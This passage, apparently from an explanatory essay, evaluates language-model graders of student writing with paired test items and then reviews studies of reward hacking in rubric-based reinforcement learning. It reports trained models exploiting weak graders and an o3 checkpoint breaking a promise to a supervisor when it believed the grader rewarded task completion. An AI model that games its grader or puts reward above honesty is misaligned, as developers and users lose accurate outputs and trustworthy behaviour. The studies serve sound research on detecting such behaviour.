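Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but no complicated method clearly beat the single rubric with GPT-4.1. Prompt optimization made results on the essays clearly worse, probably because it fitted the prompt too closely to practice answers that did not resemble students' work. The list of items seems to have helped weaker models in biology. It cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another small model, from 26.3 to 15.5.

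GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also agreed with the experts more closely than three administrative assistants did on essays, and at least as closely as three research assistants did in biology. It cost less than a thousandth as much. The comparison with people is only a pilot, and all the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

These results are a good reason to start with one prompt and a good rubric. They are weaker evidence about whether a grader detects false content, because the average distance from expert marks hardly changes if a few false essays score too high. The essay rubric also comes from the SAT, whose markers did not penalize wrong facts, so a grader could do well on this task without checking facts. The biology task tests content better, and splitting the work mainly helped the weaker models there too.

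It therefore makes sense to start with a single prompt with explicit questions about truth and reasons, and to add the separate steps only if they catch errors the prompt misses. Determining whether they do requires a different kind of test.

### Testing with pairs

The test uses pairs of texts that differ only in content or only in style.

| Change | First version | Second version | Content score should |
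|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped terms | Juliet is a person and not a star | Juliet is a star and not a person | Fall |
| Swapped terms, mirrored | Sirius is a star and not a person | Sirius is a person and not a star | Fall |
| Reversed cause | The Earth's rotation causes day and night | Day and night cause the Earth's rotation | Fall |
| False definition | A metaphor describes one thing as another | A metaphor repeats the first sound of a word | Fall |
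| Spelling | A metaphor describes one thing as another | A metafor discribes one thing as anuther | Stay the same |
| Plainer words | The Earth's rotation causes day and night | We get day and night because the Earth spins | Stay the same |

The mirrored pair is meant to catch a grader that chooses by wording alone. A grader that always picks "a person and not a star" gets the pair about Juliet right and the pair about Sirius wrong.

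We need the pairs that differ only in style because language-model graders react to style too. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those of six GPT and Llama models. The models tended to mark short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with small grammar or spelling mistakes lower. If a model lowers its content score for the misspelling "metafor", a lower score for a false definition is weaker evidence that it detected the falsehood.

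Making the content pairs takes less work than marking essays from scratch because, as Huang and colleagues point out about their planted errors, an expert only has to confirm that the change made the text wrong. Their list of errors suggests further pairs, such as dropping a qualification or extending a finding to a field where it does not apply. Some pairs should instead start from a student's real mistake and correct it, since otherwise a grader could do well by marking down whatever looks edited. Zheng and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having a model paraphrase both the faithful texts and the misleading ones.

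Three numbers then describe the grader:

1. *Content sensitivity* is the share of content pairs in which the sound version gets the higher content score, with a tie counting as half. A surface check that gives both versions the same score gets 50%.
2. *Style sensitivity* is the average size of the change in the content score when only the style changes. It should be close to zero.
3. *Separation across essays* is the chance that a randomly chosen sound essay scores above a randomly chosen false one on a different subject. This is the measure that Zheng and colleagues used.

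The third number will probably be lower than the first, since Farag and colleagues' network for recognizing shuffled essays did much worse when the two texts came from different essays. The third number is also more realistic, because a real grader doesn't have a corrected version of the essay it is marking.

If a grader lowers the content score by 2 points on average for a false definition and by 0.2 for bad spelling, it is mostly responding to content. A grader that takes off 2 points for each is just strict about errors in general. It also helps to read the grader's comments and count an error as found only if a comment identifies it.

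The number of pairs limits how precise the results can be. If a grader gets 90 out of 100 pairs right, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The designers should keep some pairs secret and never use them to improve the prompt, or they may repeat what happened to RAND's optimized prompts.

### When the grader trains the writer

In *reinforcement learning*, a language model can write many thousands of texts, and after each batch the training adjusts the model to make texts with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. Developers increasingly use rubrics and language-model graders to supply the reward for tasks that have no single right answer. Training involves far more attempts than a student would make to fool a grader, so it is likely to favor texts that exploit any weakness in the grader, even if nobody intends this.

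*Writer-R1* (2026) trains a model to write using a reward computed directly from a grader's scores. The grader scores the text on each item of a rubric, and a program divides the total by the maximum to get a reward between 0 and 1. If the grader fails to return a valid score, the reward is set to 0.4. A text that caused this failure would therefore earn more than a poor essay, although nothing suggests that the model learned to write such texts.

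In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of such training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, using rewards from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then judged the answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak grader, rewards kept rising after the three judges' scores levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three judges rejected 39% of the rubric points the model had newly earned, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders made familiar mistakes, such as giving credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement, for a reason the answer never stated, or for being on topic without making the required point.

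A better grader did not solve the whole problem. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred medical answers from the model trained with the better grader to those from the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

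Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are partly responsible. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a topic or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the answer's statements were correct or on what it left out, so adding a plausible sentence can earn points and seldom loses any. The evidence is correlational and the judges are language models, but the pattern resembles that of BABEL and e-rater, where longer essays also scored higher.

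Keeping scores separate helps here too. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fall systematically during training while the total rises. They therefore compare the model's attempts within each part of the rubric, so that a gain in one part can't hide a loss in another. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix the rubric before training by simulating how a model would exploit it and adding criteria that catch the defects. Keeping a second grader and a set of paired tests out of training is also wise, because the reward can rise without the writing improving.

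Besides particular tricks, training may also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

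The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
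3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can then finish its work only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

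| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader was rewarding. During training, the gap also grew on a second test of honesty and, on average, on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. It hardly changed when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

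These were coding and office tasks, and the models were not the ones that OpenAI released. It is not known whether training on essay scores has the same effect, but the same method could test it. Researchers could train one copy of a writing model on documents saying that its grader checks facts and its developers care only about style, and another on documents saying that its grader checks only style and its developers care about facts. They could then count the false claims each copy writes. If the second copy made many more, the model's accuracy would depend on its belief that the grader was checking facts.
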